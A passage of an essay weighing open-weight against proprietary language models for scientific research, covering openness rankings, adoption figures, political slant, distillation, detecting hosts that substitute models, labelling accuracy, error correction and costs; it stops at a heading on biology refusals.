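The scoring counts all 14 points equally, which is a weakness for scientists. A peer-reviewed paper earns as much as the training data, although the data is far more useful to someone trying to trace a model's behaviour. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse accept that other users may want other weightings. They also expected companies to lobby for whichever criterion was easiest to meet, which seems to be the licence. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* notes that half of the ten most used models in Mozilla's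 report have an approved open source licence, but that this doesn't make them open source AI.

The survey has grown into the European Open Source AI Index, which the Dutch Research Council helps to fund. Its August 2026 list appears to run from most to least open. YuLan-Mini, Apertus, BLOOMZ, Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 come first, Pythia is eighth, and Qwen is sixth from last. Many new models rank in the middle because their makers started from Llama or Mistral and inherited their gaps in openness, according to the European Open Source AI Index (2025). Country of origin is a poor guide to openness, since YuLan-Mini, from a university school, and Qwen, from a company, are both Chinese.

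None of the sixteen notable releases Mozilla counted came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. But the count covers well-known releases, and complete releases do exist, though few people have heard of them. Mozilla's own introduction praises one, a Swiss national model that came with its weights, data and training code.

### Models released whole

| Model | Largest version | What the developer publishes besides weights | Who pays |
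|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 (Ai2) | 32 billion parameters | Training data, training code, intermediate versions | A non-profit, with US government and NVIDIA money |
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | 70 billion | Training data and code | Swiss public institutions |
| Pythia (EleutherAI) | 12 billion | Training code, the order of the data, 154 intermediate versions of each model | A non-profit, with computing from the company Stability AI |
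| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | 3 billion | Data mixture and training code | A company |

A fully open model can become less open over time. EleutherAI still provides the weights and code for Pythia, but no longer distributes The Pile, the text used to train it.

Researchers need more than open weights to study how a model memorises and forgets information during training. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) describes a study in which researchers added new information to Olmo's training data and tracked how the model memorised and forgot it. To see what happens during ordinary training, they had to start from an intermediate version of the model, mix the information into the usual texts, continue training on the texts that come next, and test the model at intervals. With the weights alone, they could have taught the finished model a new fact, but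 they could not have observed this process. They also had to be able to search the training data to confirm that the information was new.

It is less clear whether these models are good enough for everyday research. SourceForge's *Ai2 OLMoE* page lists Olmo 3, which Ai2 trained on about 9 trillion tokens. The page repeats a claim that the model's 32-billion-parameter reasoning version is the strongest fully open reasoning model to date and close to its "closed-weight peers" in mathematics and code. This reads like the developer's publicity, and the comparison is probably with models of similar size. Olmo 3 is also a year old. Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the leading open-weight models, has nearly 90 times as many parameters, and the gap in ability is unlikely to be small. This gap matters less for sorting speeches into three categories than for proving theorems.

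Much of the difference in size is due to money. Apertus, which a public consortium trained on public supercomputers, comes closest to the CERN-like effort that Spirling called for, but it's a national project. In the United States, the National Science Foundation and NVIDIA announced $152 million in 2025 for Ai2 to build open models for science, roughly a tenth of what CERN spends in a year.

The European Union funds computing more than models. The European Commission's *Europe's Open-Source AI Landscape* describes 19 "AI Factories" that give start-ups and small firms free processor time, and presents TildeOpen, a 30-billion-parameter model from the Latvian company Tilde, as an early result. The European Open Source AI Index ranks TildeOpen about thirty places below Apertus for openness. Public money apparently doesn't guarantee a fully open model, so funders who want one would have to require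 it.

### What researchers choose in practice

Dunivin's study of model use, published in August 2026, is the best guide to whether scientists are choosing openness. It started from 21.34 million full-text articles and narrowed them down in steps:

1. A dictionary search found possible model names in 339,787 papers. Many were false alarms, since "solar" rarely refers to the language model SOLAR.
2. For ambiguous names, a small trained classifier judged from the surrounding words whether the authors meant a language model. This left 220,844 papers.
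3. Another classifier separated models that the authors had used from models they only mentioned, leaving 178,531.
4. A third removed statements such as "we used ChatGPT to improve the English", leaving 167,451.
5. Restricting the dates to January 2023 through June 2026 left 157,446.

The first two classifiers agreed with their training labels about nine times in ten, so some papers will be misclassified. These errors would distort the trends only if they were biased toward particular model families.

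Dunivin then set aside the 59.9% of papers that used several families. In 2026, 87.2% of those included an open-weight family, but researchers who compare models tend to include many kinds. Among single-family papers, open-weight use reached 44.0% in 2026. Qwen alone accounted for 22.0% of these papers, and Chinese-developed models for 60.5% of the open-weight choices. Qwen also overtook Llama in Hugging Face downloads in February 2026, by 942 million to 476 million, according to UC Today.

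Dunivin could identify the country of the first or last author's institution for 48,129 of the single-family papers. After adjusting for date and research field, papers with a Chinese institution had 2.23 times the odds of using an open-weight model of papers with no visible link to China. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so if 30% of comparable papers without a link used open weights, about 49% of papers with a Chinese institution would.

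Dunivin denies that this shows a turn to open science, because researchers at Chinese institutions favour Chinese open-weight models, not open-weight models in general.

This is convincing about the difference between the two groups but less informative about the researchers with no visible link to China, who account for 9.2 points of the 23.1-point rise in open-weight use since 2023. In 2026 they were still about twice as likely to choose a non-Chinese open-weight model as a Chinese one, and some of them may well have read Spirling. Dunivin also could find a country for only 39.5% of the 2026 papers that used Qwen, even after a search of author profiles.

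The developer of Qwen, the most popular open-weight family, documents little about how its models are trained. Scientists who moved from GPT to Qwen can keep a copy of the model they used, but they know hardly more about what went into it.

### Political censorship

Chinese rules from 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and chatbots such as DeepSeek's have refused to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre or given the government's line. Some of this behavior comes from filters in the company's app, which a downloaded copy doesn't include, but some comes from training and remains in the weights.

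A slant is harder to notice than a refusal, which gives the political scientist an apology where she expected a label. The model might, for example, label criticism of Beijing as "hostile" more readily than the same criticism of Washington. Her validation sample could easily miss this. If 0.5% of her 50,000 speeches are about China, a random sample of 400 will contain about two of them.

She can still detect the slant if she looks for it. She can have people label a separate sample of a few hundred China speeches, or swap the countries in copies of the speeches and see whether the labels change. If the developer has released the version from before fine-tuning, she can run the same test on that and learn roughly which stage introduced the slant. But she can't tell without the training data whether somebody intended it, since a model trained on a lot of Chinese news would show some of the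 same slant anyway.

The same tests make sense for American models, whose developers also decide how the models should respond to political questions. With open weights, other people can at least try to undo those decisions. In 2025, Perplexity published a retrained copy of DeepSeek-R1 meant to answer the questions the original avoided.

### Models that learned from other models

Developers often train one model on the answers of another, usually a stronger one, which is called distillation. A developer who keeps the training data private can do this without naming the model that supplied the answers. Sometimes developers do name it. The European Open Source AI Index lists the starting point of one entry as "DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B", a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on answers from its own R1. Stanford's Alpaca, from 2023, was a Llama model trained on answers from one of OpenAI's proprietary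 models.

This matters when a researcher uses a second model to check the first. Suppose the political scientist labels her speeches with GPT, repeats the work with an open-weight model, and finds that the two nearly always agree. If the open model was trained on GPT's answers, it may repeat GPT's mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that the labels are correct. A study comparing the political leanings of the two models would be even less reliable, because one model would partly be a copy of the other.

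Outsiders usually can't establish that one model was distilled, or trained on another model's outputs. A model that introduces itself as ChatGPT raises suspicion, but ChatGPT conversations are all over the web, and a developer could have collected them unintentionally. Shared mistakes are much easier to find. If two models each mislabel 10% of speeches and their errors are unrelated, both should be wrong on about 1%, or 4 speeches in a validation sample of 400. If both are wrong on 25, their errors are related. The cause may be distillation, or some speeches may be hard for everyone to label. Either way, a researcher using the models for annotation should not treat the second as an independent check on the first.

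### Hosts that run something else

Researchers who use an open-weight model through a host also depend on the host's honesty. It can save money by secretly running a smaller model, or a compressed copy of the right one. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested several ways for a customer to find out:

- **Training a program to recognise the model's style.** It couldn't tell compressed models from the originals, scoring about 50%, which is what guessing would give.
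- **Asking the model what it is.** Models gave their family and maker at best, and a hidden instruction from the host could often make them claim to be another model.
- **Running a benchmark.** On one large set of exam questions, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters scored 78.2% in its original form and 77.8% compressed.
- **Comparing many answers statistically with those of a trusted copy.** This sometimes worked if the host replaced every answer, but failed if it replaced only a fifth of them.
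- **Comparing the probabilities of the words.** This was the strongest software test, but it requires a host that reports probabilities and a trusted copy to compare them with.

Cai and colleagues see more promise in secure hardware, which can certify what software and weights a server is running. In their trial with 64 simultaneous requests, it reduced output by less than 3%. But the host has to install the hardware, and a dishonest host has no reason to do so.

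Text-only tests have improved since. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, scores each answer by how much it would surprise the model that the host claims to be running:

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Here sₜ is the surprise at token t (higher for less probable tokens), Hₜ is the average surprise expected at that point under the claimed model, and σₜ² is the variance of that surprise. Answers that came from the claimed model should mostly score near zero. Since hosts use different settings, the method first finds the temperature at which the whole batch averages about zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. Too many of them suggest that another model wrote some of the text.

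*API-TAIL* tested simulated hosts that used a substitute model for a tenth of their answers. With 200 requests, which cost less than 16 cents, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. It wrongly flagged each honest host at most 6.9% of the time. Detection rates were lowest when the substitute was the previous version of the same model, and in one of those settings the substitution was never detected.

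Hosts can change how a model runs without committing fraud. In the same experiment, ten of 36 services offering Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it ran heavily compressed weights, added their own system prompt or ignored the temperature the customer had asked for. A researcher who writes only "we used Qwen3.8-27B" hasn't said which of these versions produced the data.

The political scientist has a simpler defence, which is to mix her unpublished validation speeches at random among the 50,000. A host may recognise a famous benchmark and use the right model for it, but it can't recognise these speeches, so she can use them to measure the errors of whatever models it actually ran, including any substitutes. This protects her finding about the parties, but it wouldn't protect a claim about Qwen.

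Researchers who use proprietary models can face the same problem if they buy access from unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 such resellers used in 187 papers, many by authors in places where the official services aren't available. The team tested three of the resellers closely. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. Of 24 reseller endpoints (each one model from one reseller), 11 failed a test that identifies models by their answers to specially chosen questions. Zhang and colleagues note that such a test can't prove which model was running, or that anyone meant to deceive.

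Zhang and colleagues could make the comparison because Google still offered the genuine model. Once a provider retires a proprietary model, nobody outside the company has a genuine copy to compare with. Anyone who has kept an open model's weights still has a genuine copy, and a researcher who can afford to run the model herself doesn't need to test a host.

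## The accuracy objection

A researcher who runs an open-weight model on her own machine knows exactly which model she used, but she may also know that a better one was for sale. Suppose a proprietary model makes fewer mistakes on the political scientist's speeches than any model she can download. A colleague might tell her that choosing the open one for her readers' sake lets them down, because what they want most is the right figure for each party. The objection runs as follows:

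1. Researchers owe their readers, and the people they study, the most accurate measurement available.
2. Proprietary models give the most accurate measurements.
3. So a researcher who avoids proprietary models on principle can be doing something wrong.

Volunteers who spent an afternoon answering a researcher's questions could also fairly object if she then sorted their answers with a tool she knew to be worse.

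### How far behind open-weight models are

On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale, with a score of 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) converted such gaps into days by finding when a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

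These figures depend on when the lag is measured. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot put its weights online on 4 November, and the lag grows daily until somebody releases a better open model. At launch, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 and DeepSeek-R1 was 130. Raschka adds that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, but researchers can't use those.

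The research group Epoch AI says its Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. In May 2026, the group found that open-weight models had trailed proprietary ones by an average of eight points since January, a lag of four months, and compared this gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. By Mozilla's count, the best open-weight model was five points behind the best proprietary model on 1 September.

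A gap in points can change quickly. On another scale, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Mozilla found the best open-weight model three points behind the leader in September. Kimi K3.1 Pro was also three points behind when Moonshot first offered it on 23 October, with 55 to Claude Opus 5.5's 58. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that this put it ahead of GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1. Six weeks later, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put it 11 or 12 points behind the top proprietary models, most likely because Anthropic and others had released stronger models in the meantime. The next big open release will probably narrow the gap again.

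For long tasks, Mozilla estimates a lag of 4.4 months from data by METR, an organisation that tests how long a task models can complete. METR measures length by how long a skilled person takes, and looks for the length at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, this was about 12 hours. In Mozilla's analysis, the figure for proprietary models doubles every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means that they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long:

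2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74

When the best proprietary model can complete half of 12-hour tasks, the best open-weight model should therefore be able to complete half of tasks that take about seven hours. Mozilla concludes that either kind will do for tasks under eight hours and neither for tasks over twelve. These cutoffs are too sharp, because a model with a 12-hour limit still fails half of the 12-hour tasks and completes some longer ones. Mozilla also estimates that the limit for open-weight models is doubling every 3.9 months, faster than for proprietary models, which would close the gap if it continued.

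### Larger gaps on less familiar tests

Open-weight models are further behind on some tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity as of October 2026, and about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. According to Import AI (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute estimated the cybersecurity lag at four to seven months in the summer, down from six to ten through most of 2025. When Kimi K3 came out, The Decoder noted that it was close to the leading proprietary models on popular benchmarks but far behind in cybersecurity and mathematics.

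*How far behind are open models?*, a post-January 2025 analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a similar pattern. Open models were four to six months behind on benchmarks with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Contamination and developers tuning their models for public tests may explain part of the difference. The political scientist's hand-labelled speeches are also a private test, so the gap on her task may be larger than on a leaderboard.

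She may also be unable to run the best open-weight model. According to Mozilla, the best model that fits on a single server scores ten points below the top of the Intelligence Index, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor scores 23 below. For researchers who want to keep everything on their own machines, these gaps matter more than the one between Kimi and Claude.

Proprietary models are generally the most capable, about three to seven months ahead of open models on most of these measures, but this doesn't mean they are more accurate at a particular piece of research.

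### Labelling texts

A model that can work alone for half a day may be no better at a short task, such as deciding whether a speech presents climate policy as a threat to jobs. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compares 18 models on 37 labelling tasks of this kind from 21 published social science studies. One task, for example, was to decide whether a sentence from a British party manifesto leans left or right on the economy. The texts, which included tweets, news articles and survey answers, already had labels, mostly from people, that the team treated as correct. The models labelled the texts again, with at least five versions of the instructions for each task, and produced 13 million labels.

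Besides counting wrong labels, the team checked whether a researcher using the models' labels would have reached the wrong conclusion. They wrote 2,361 hypotheses, such as that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic sentences than Labour ones, and tested each with the original labels and with the models' labels. They counted an error whenever only one of the two tests showed a statistically significant difference, or both did but in opposite directions.

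| Model | Found a difference that wasn't there | Missed a real difference | Wrong conclusions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (proprietary) | 26.3% | 31.7% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 26.3% | 32.4% | 31.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 25.7% | 32.4% | 31.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 26.9% | 32.4% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini (proprietary) | 28.7% | 32.1% | 33.1% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 26.8% | 34.5% | 33.2% |
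| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 29.3% | 37.0% | 36.6% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 31.0% | 43.8% | 42.2% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 25.8% | 59.1% | 50.3% |
| Labels picked at random | 8.0% | 93.0% | 52.6% |

The last column gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference, and includes cases where the model's labels reversed the difference.

GPT-4o did best, but it beat a Qwen model that anyone could download by only 0.3 percentage points. Size mattered much more than openness. The smallest Llama model was barely better than random labels. Most of the improvement came by 8 billion parameters, and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen did no better than the 32-billion one. The choice of task mattered even more. The rate of wrong conclusions ranged from 5% for spotting humour to over 65% for some models when classifying political ideology or how a text frames an issue.

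These models date from 2024 and 2025, and both kinds have improved a lot since, so the comparison can't show which kind would label the speeches better today. But if extra size had already stopped helping much at 32 billion parameters, a few months' lead in general ability is unlikely to make a large difference to simple labels. Stoltz and colleagues cite several studies in which smaller or older models matched or beat the newest ones, and one in which plain word lists or pattern matching could beat language models on some tasks.

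Many researchers may think GPT is the most accurate choice because it's the one they have seen tested. Baumann and colleagues reviewed 93 papers that evaluate models for labelling or advise on using them. GPT models appeared in over 80%, while Llama and Qwen appeared less often.

The overall error rate of 31% is alarming, but it doesn't mean that a third of published studies are wrong. The team counts an error when a difference is just significant with human labels and just misses significance with a model's, even though the two estimates may be almost identical. The rate of false findings approached 70% for differences close to the significance threshold, but errors were common far from it too. The team had also removed texts that the human labellers disagreed about, which should have made labelling easier for the models than it would be in practice.

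### When a better score gives a worse answer

Taken literally, the duty to use the most accurate measurement available would rule out both open and proprietary models. The political scientist could hire three trained readers to label all 50,000 speeches and settle their disagreements by discussion. That would probably be more accurate than any model, but hardly anyone thinks she is obliged to do it. She owes her readers a measurement accurate enough for her claim and an honest account of its errors. In a comparison between two groups, the kind of error can matter more than the number of errors.

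Suppose that 30% of Party A's speeches really do present climate policy as a threat to jobs, against 20% of Party B's. The sensitivity of a model is the share of those speeches that it labels correctly. Its specificity is the share of all the other speeches that it labels correctly. The share that she measures for a party is then

measured share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

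With both at 0.90, Party A's measured share is 0.90 × 30% + 0.10 × 70% = 34%. The same calculation gives 26% for Party B.

| Model's errors | Party A | Party B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the true shares) | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity 0.90 for both parties | 34% | 26% | 8 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity 0.95 for both parties | 32% | 23% | 9 points |
| Sensitivity 0.90 for both; specificity 0.90 for A, 0.95 for B | 34% | 22% | 12 points |
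| Sensitivity 0.90 for both; specificity 0.95 for A, 0.90 for B | 30.5% | 26% | 4.5 points |

When the error rates are the same for both parties, the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which here is 0.8 for the weaker model and 0.9 for the stronger one. Such errors make a real difference look smaller, but they can't create or reverse one as long as the model does better than chance.

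Unequal errors can widen or narrow the measured gap between parties. A model's specificity might well differ between parties, for example because Party A's members talk about factories and wages in every speech and the model mislabels this as a complaint about climate policy. If the parties gave equal numbers of speeches, the model in the last two rows labels about 92% of them correctly, compared with 90% in the second row. Yet it turns a gap of 10 points into 12 or 4.5, depending on which party's speeches it mislabels more often.

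It could also create a gap where none exists. If the true share were 20% for both parties, a specificity of 0.90 for one and 0.95 for the other would produce measured shares of 26% and 22%. With 25,000 speeches from each party, that four-point gap would be highly significant in an ordinary statistical test. More speeches wouldn't help, because the test accounts for chance but not for the model's bias.

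A proprietary model's higher overall score doesn't guarantee a better answer about the parties, which weakens the objection. A slightly less accurate model can be the better choice if its errors are known and equal across the parties. This doesn't favour open models as such, since either kind can make more errors on one party than the other.

### Correcting the figures

If the political scientist knows the errors, she can remove most of their effect. Turning the formula round gives

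true share = (measured share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For Party B in the 12-point case, that is (0.22 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.17 / 0.85 = 20%, which is correct. But she has to estimate the error rates separately for each party, and her validation sample of 400 may be too small for that. If it contains 200 speeches from Party A, about 140 don't present climate policy as a threat, so her estimate of specificity could easily be off by five points. To reliably tell a specificity of 0.90 from one of 0.95, she would need more than 1,000 labelled speeches.

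She can make the correction more simply. If the model labels 34% of Party A's validation speeches as presenting a threat and people label 30% of the same speeches that way, the model's figure is four points too high. She subtracts four points from the model's figure for all of Party A's speeches, then does the same for Party B using its own validation speeches. This only works if she picked the validation speeches at random. Design-based supervised learning, one of the methods Baumann and colleagues tested, applies the same idea to more complicated analyses. It accounts for any bias in the model, provided every text had a known, nonzero chance of going to a human reader.

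After the correction, a more accurate model still gives a more precise result. If d is the share of validation speeches on which the model and the people disagree, and n is the number of validation speeches from a party, the margin of error on that party's share is roughly

1.96 × √(d / n)

With 200 speeches per party, this comes to about 4.4 points for a model whose labels match people's 90% of the time and 3.7 points for one whose labels match 93% of the time. With the human labels alone, the figure would be about 6.4 points for Party A.

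To get from 4.4 to 3.7 points with the weaker, open model, the political scientist needs about 570 labelled speeches instead of 400. At two minutes a speech, labelling the extra 170 takes less than a day. That work makes up for the three-point difference in accuracy, but she has no way to bring back a proprietary model that its provider has retired. If the open model agreed with people only 70% of the time, she would need over 1,700 labelled speeches, and the objection would look much stronger.

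Baumann and colleagues tested how well such corrections work. When they mixed some human labels in with a model's, a difference still appeared for 30% to 38% of the hypotheses where none existed. Confidence-driven inference, which has people label more of the texts a model is likely to get wrong, cut this to the conventional 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But corrections also made the tests more cautious, and the rate of missed or reversed differences rose by up to 60 percentage points.

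The team also found that using 1,000 human labels alone gave wrong conclusions about 20% of the time, which was better on average than every method that used a model. This seems to contradict the calculation above, where the model helps. One likely reason is that the team split each task with several categories into yes-or-no questions, so many of their categories are rare. If only 5% of texts belong to a category, the human labels vary little, and a model that gets 10% of the texts wrong can add more noise than it removes. Their datasets were also small, with at most about 10,000 texts each, so 1,000 human labels covered at least a tenth of each. The political scientist has 50,000 speeches and a fairly common category, so the model should be more useful to her.

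### Choosing a model to get the result

Researchers can also reach wrong conclusions by looking too hard for the best model. Baumann and colleagues call it "LLM hacking" when a researcher's choice of model, instructions or settings leads to a wrong conclusion, whether or not the researcher intended it. By choosing among 18 models and a few wordings of the instructions, they could produce a significant difference in 94.4% of cases where there was none. Where there was a real difference, they could hide it in 98.1% of cases and reverse it in 68.3%. Even when they chose only among the seven best models, they could still produce false findings in 69.7% of cases.

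So "we used the most accurate model" is a weak defence if the researcher decided which model was most accurate only after seeing the results. Baumann and colleagues recommend publicly registering the choice of model and instructions in advance, and reporting every combination tried. Picking the model on a validation sample is legitimate, but in their tests it reduced the rate of wrong conclusions by only about four percentage points compared with always using GPT-4o, which performed best in 49% of cases.

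### Starting with a small model

Stoltz and colleagues advise social scientists to use the smallest model that does the job, because more people can then repeat the work on their own computers, and repeating it takes less energy. They estimate that an ordinary consumer graphics processor can hold a model of 2 or 3 billion parameters at 32 bits per weight, or one of 16 to 24 billion compressed to 4 bits.

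Baumann and colleagues instead advise using the most capable model available. But they found little benefit beyond about 30 billion parameters, so a model of about that size could be a compromise. At 4 bits per weight, a 32-billion-parameter model takes up 32 × 4 / 8 = 16 gigabytes, which is too much for a typical consumer graphics card with 8 to 12 gigabytes, but a university could easily run it. A 1-billion-parameter model runs on almost any computer, but it would be a poor choice if its labels led to the wrong conclusion half the time.

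Both groups want researchers to test the model on their own task. Stoltz and colleagues don't trust published comparisons as a substitute. They cite a review of 76 papers that claimed machine learning solved a type of equation faster than standard methods; 60 of those papers had made the standard methods look worse than they were. They also doubt that general benchmarks measure anything as broad as their names suggest. One popular test, for example, includes questions on moral judgement whose "correct" answers come from small groups of online workers. They recommend that researchers build their own benchmark by labelling part of their material by hand. The political scientist's validation sample is a benchmark of this kind.

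She could start with an open model of around 30 billion parameters and check its labels on that sample, separately for each party. If the errors are too large or too uneven, she can rewrite the instruction, move to a bigger open model, or fine-tune the small one on labelled speeches that she keeps out of the validation sample. Stoltz and colleagues describe a study of political stances in social media posts in which fine-tuned models tended to improve with more examples. If none of this works, the errors she has measured give her a good reason to try a proprietary model.

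### Tasks that no open-weight model can do

Correction works for counts and averages, but it can't fix a program that doesn't run or supply a proof that the model failed to find. If only a proprietary model can do such a task, researchers may have to either use it or not do the study. In that case, the accuracy objection outweighs the ethical case for open models.

A model that trails on a benchmark may still be able to do the work. Mozilla reports that Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 points on a test of professional knowledge work scored with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. A lead of that size means winning about 63% of direct comparisons, so Kimi K3's work was better more than a third of the time.

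Other gaps are wide enough to rule a model out. According to Mozilla, when asked to find several pieces of information scattered through a text of a million tokens, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 89% of the time and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro 41%. A historian who needs to connect details across a whole archive would have good reason to use Gemini. But she should first try a method that Stoltz and colleagues suggest for collections such as interview transcripts, in which software finds the relevant passages and gives only those to the model. A small model on her own machine may be able to handle them.

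Research that an AI agent does largely by itself is probably the clearest case. If a chemist wants a model to write, run and debug a simulation that would take a skilled programmer ten hours, the best open-weight model may fail where a proprietary one succeeds about half the time.

The exception may not last long for any particular task. If open-weight models stay three to seven months behind, one of them will often be able to do the work before a journal has finished reviewing the paper. A researcher who has to use a proprietary model can keep her inputs, rerun the analysis on an open model once one is good enough, and report whether the result held up.

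## Cost, refusals, misuse and sudden loss of access

A proprietary model's accuracy helps only the researchers who can use it. Some can't afford it, some work on subjects it refuses to discuss, and any of them can lose access suddenly. Supporters of open weights cite these problems as reasons to prefer open models. But a large open-weight model is also expensive to run, and the filters that frustrate biologists exist because some requests are dangerous.

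### What it costs to label 50,000 speeches

A hosted model can label the political scientist's speeches cheaply. Suppose a speech averages 1,000 tokens, her instruction adds 200, and the model replies with a five-token label. She would send 60 million tokens and get 250,000 back. In July most hosts charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for the open-weight Kimi K3. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page lists prices of $8 and $40 for a proprietary model near the top of the market, which only vetted organisations can use.

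| Model | Label only | With 500 tokens of reasoning before each label |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, hosted | $184 | $559 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | $490 | $1,490 |

Either bill triples when the model uses reasoning. Labelling the 400 validation speeches by hand takes about 13 hours at two minutes each. At $20 an hour, that costs $267, more than the cheapest run.

She could also use her own computer. Willison (2026) ran Qwen3.8-27B on a laptop in November, and at 4 bits per weight this model takes up 13.5 gigabytes. If her laptop reads 300 tokens a second, it would process the speeches in about 56 hours and use perhaps two dollars' worth of electricity. Having the model reason would take much longer, because it generates tokens far more slowly than it reads them. At 20 tokens a second, the extra 25 million tokens would take about two weeks.

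The largest open-weight models are expensive to run. Kimi K3.1 Pro fills about 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits per weight, so it needs at least 18 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which would probably cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to buy. A laboratory that rented them for $2 an hour each would pay $36 an hour, or about $26,000 a month, whether or not anybody was using the model. To match the price of a host that charges $3 per million input tokens, the laboratory would have to process 12 million tokens an hour, day and night, but the political scientist would need the machines for only five hours.

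Researchers can use open-weight models through hosting companies instead of running the models themselves. Thoughtworks, a consultancy, leaves out this option when it compares running an open-weight model to building a commercial kitchen instead of ordering food. Several companies can host the same model, and competition between them gives researchers some, but not complete, protection against price rises. According to Mozilla, DeepSeek raised its output prices on 16 August to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, the first increase in the list price of an open model. Open models are still usually cheaper, and Mozilla put the best open model at 60% of the price of the leading proprietary model in September.

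Running open models may be harder than paying for them. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 software developers, 27% named high computing costs as a difficulty with open models, more than named any other difficulty. But developers who had given up on open models complained about cost no more often than those who still used them. They did report more trouble running the models. University laboratories seldom employ anyone to look after a server, so they are likely to find this harder than software companies do.

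A hosted model is the cheapest option for a single study, and a researcher without a grant can afford it more easily than a new computer. This fits the earlier finding that researchers in richer countries use more open-weight models. But for a laboratory that labels texts every week, each new job on its own small machine costs almost nothing.

### Sharing one copy among many researchers

Universities can make a large model affordable by sharing it. If forty research groups share the 18 rented processors, each group pays about $650 a month, and the processors sit idle much less.

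NDIF (the National Deep Inference Fabric) and its European counterpart, eDIF, already share models this way with people who study their internal calculations. With NDIF, a researcher writes a short program on her own computer, specifying which of the model's internal values to read or change. NDIF runs the program on a copy of the model that many users share, then sends back the results. She still depends on someone else's server and choice of models, but she can run the same weights elsewhere if the service closes.

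Some universities also jointly host ordinary chat models, and at least one data science course now uses only open-weight models provided by a university consortium. Several of these models would fit on a student's laptop.

Fernando Pérez and two colleagues made a broader case in an August comment in *Nature*, *Why scientists should lead the shift away from AI mega data centres*. By Strasser's summary, they argue that researchers can reduce AI's environmental footprint and gain more control over their tools by running publicly available models on local machines.

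The environmental argument depends mostly on using a small model, while the argument about control applies to models of any size. A 27-billion-parameter model does far less arithmetic per token than the largest models, wherever it runs. A busy data centre may even use less energy per speech than a laptop running the same model, because it handles many requests at once. Researchers may also label more speeches when a model costs less to run. If a researcher halves the energy per label but labels three times as many speeches, she uses 50% more energy. So the comment gives scientists a good reason to stop using a huge model for small jobs, but it doesn't establish that moving the work to a local machine saves energy.

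### Free ChatGPT for 100,000 researchers

In July 2026 OpenAI announced that it planned to give 100,000 scientists free access to its best models, starting with 10,000 that summer and expanding through 2027 (*Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*). Each approved researcher can invite four collaborators, who count towards the total. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) reported that participants get roughly the equivalent of a $200-a-month account for a year. At that price, 100,000 accounts would be worth $240 million for the year.

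The plan is worth $2,400 to someone who was paying for the subscription herself. But it is open only to people at selected institutions, which must grant degrees and do a lot of research. A lecturer at a small teaching college, who probably has the least money for software, doesn't qualify. Axios points out that the plan also doesn't include access to the weights and training data, which many people who study AI itself have asked for.

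Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI gives 100,000 scientists free AI, and shows how*, connects the offer to a fall in OpenAI's running costs, and Outlook Business sees it as part of a strategy to embed the company's technology in research. Both explanations seem right, and neither makes the offer dishonest. Software companies have given students free copies for decades, hoping they would later buy the product.

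This creates more dependence for some uses than for others. Code that a physicist writes with Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, will still run when the free year ends. A historian who has ChatGPT classify letters for an archive that grows every month will have to either pay or switch models. If she switches, she has to validate the new model and work out whether a shift in the results comes from the letters or from the switch.

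The plan is also better suited to assistance than to measurement. It covers ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and Codex, but OpenAI's list of benefits doesn't mention API credit. Without the API, the historian can't easily request a dated snapshot. A scientist can reasonably accept the free account for code, drafts and reading, but it would be unwise to build a long-running measurement on it, because OpenAI could decline to extend the offer.

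The effects of habit are harder to measure in money. A student who learns to do research only through one company's product may find it hard to switch, and a department that has given up its own server won't quickly rebuild it. A department could accept the company's accounts and still run a small open model.

### Why providers block questions about biology

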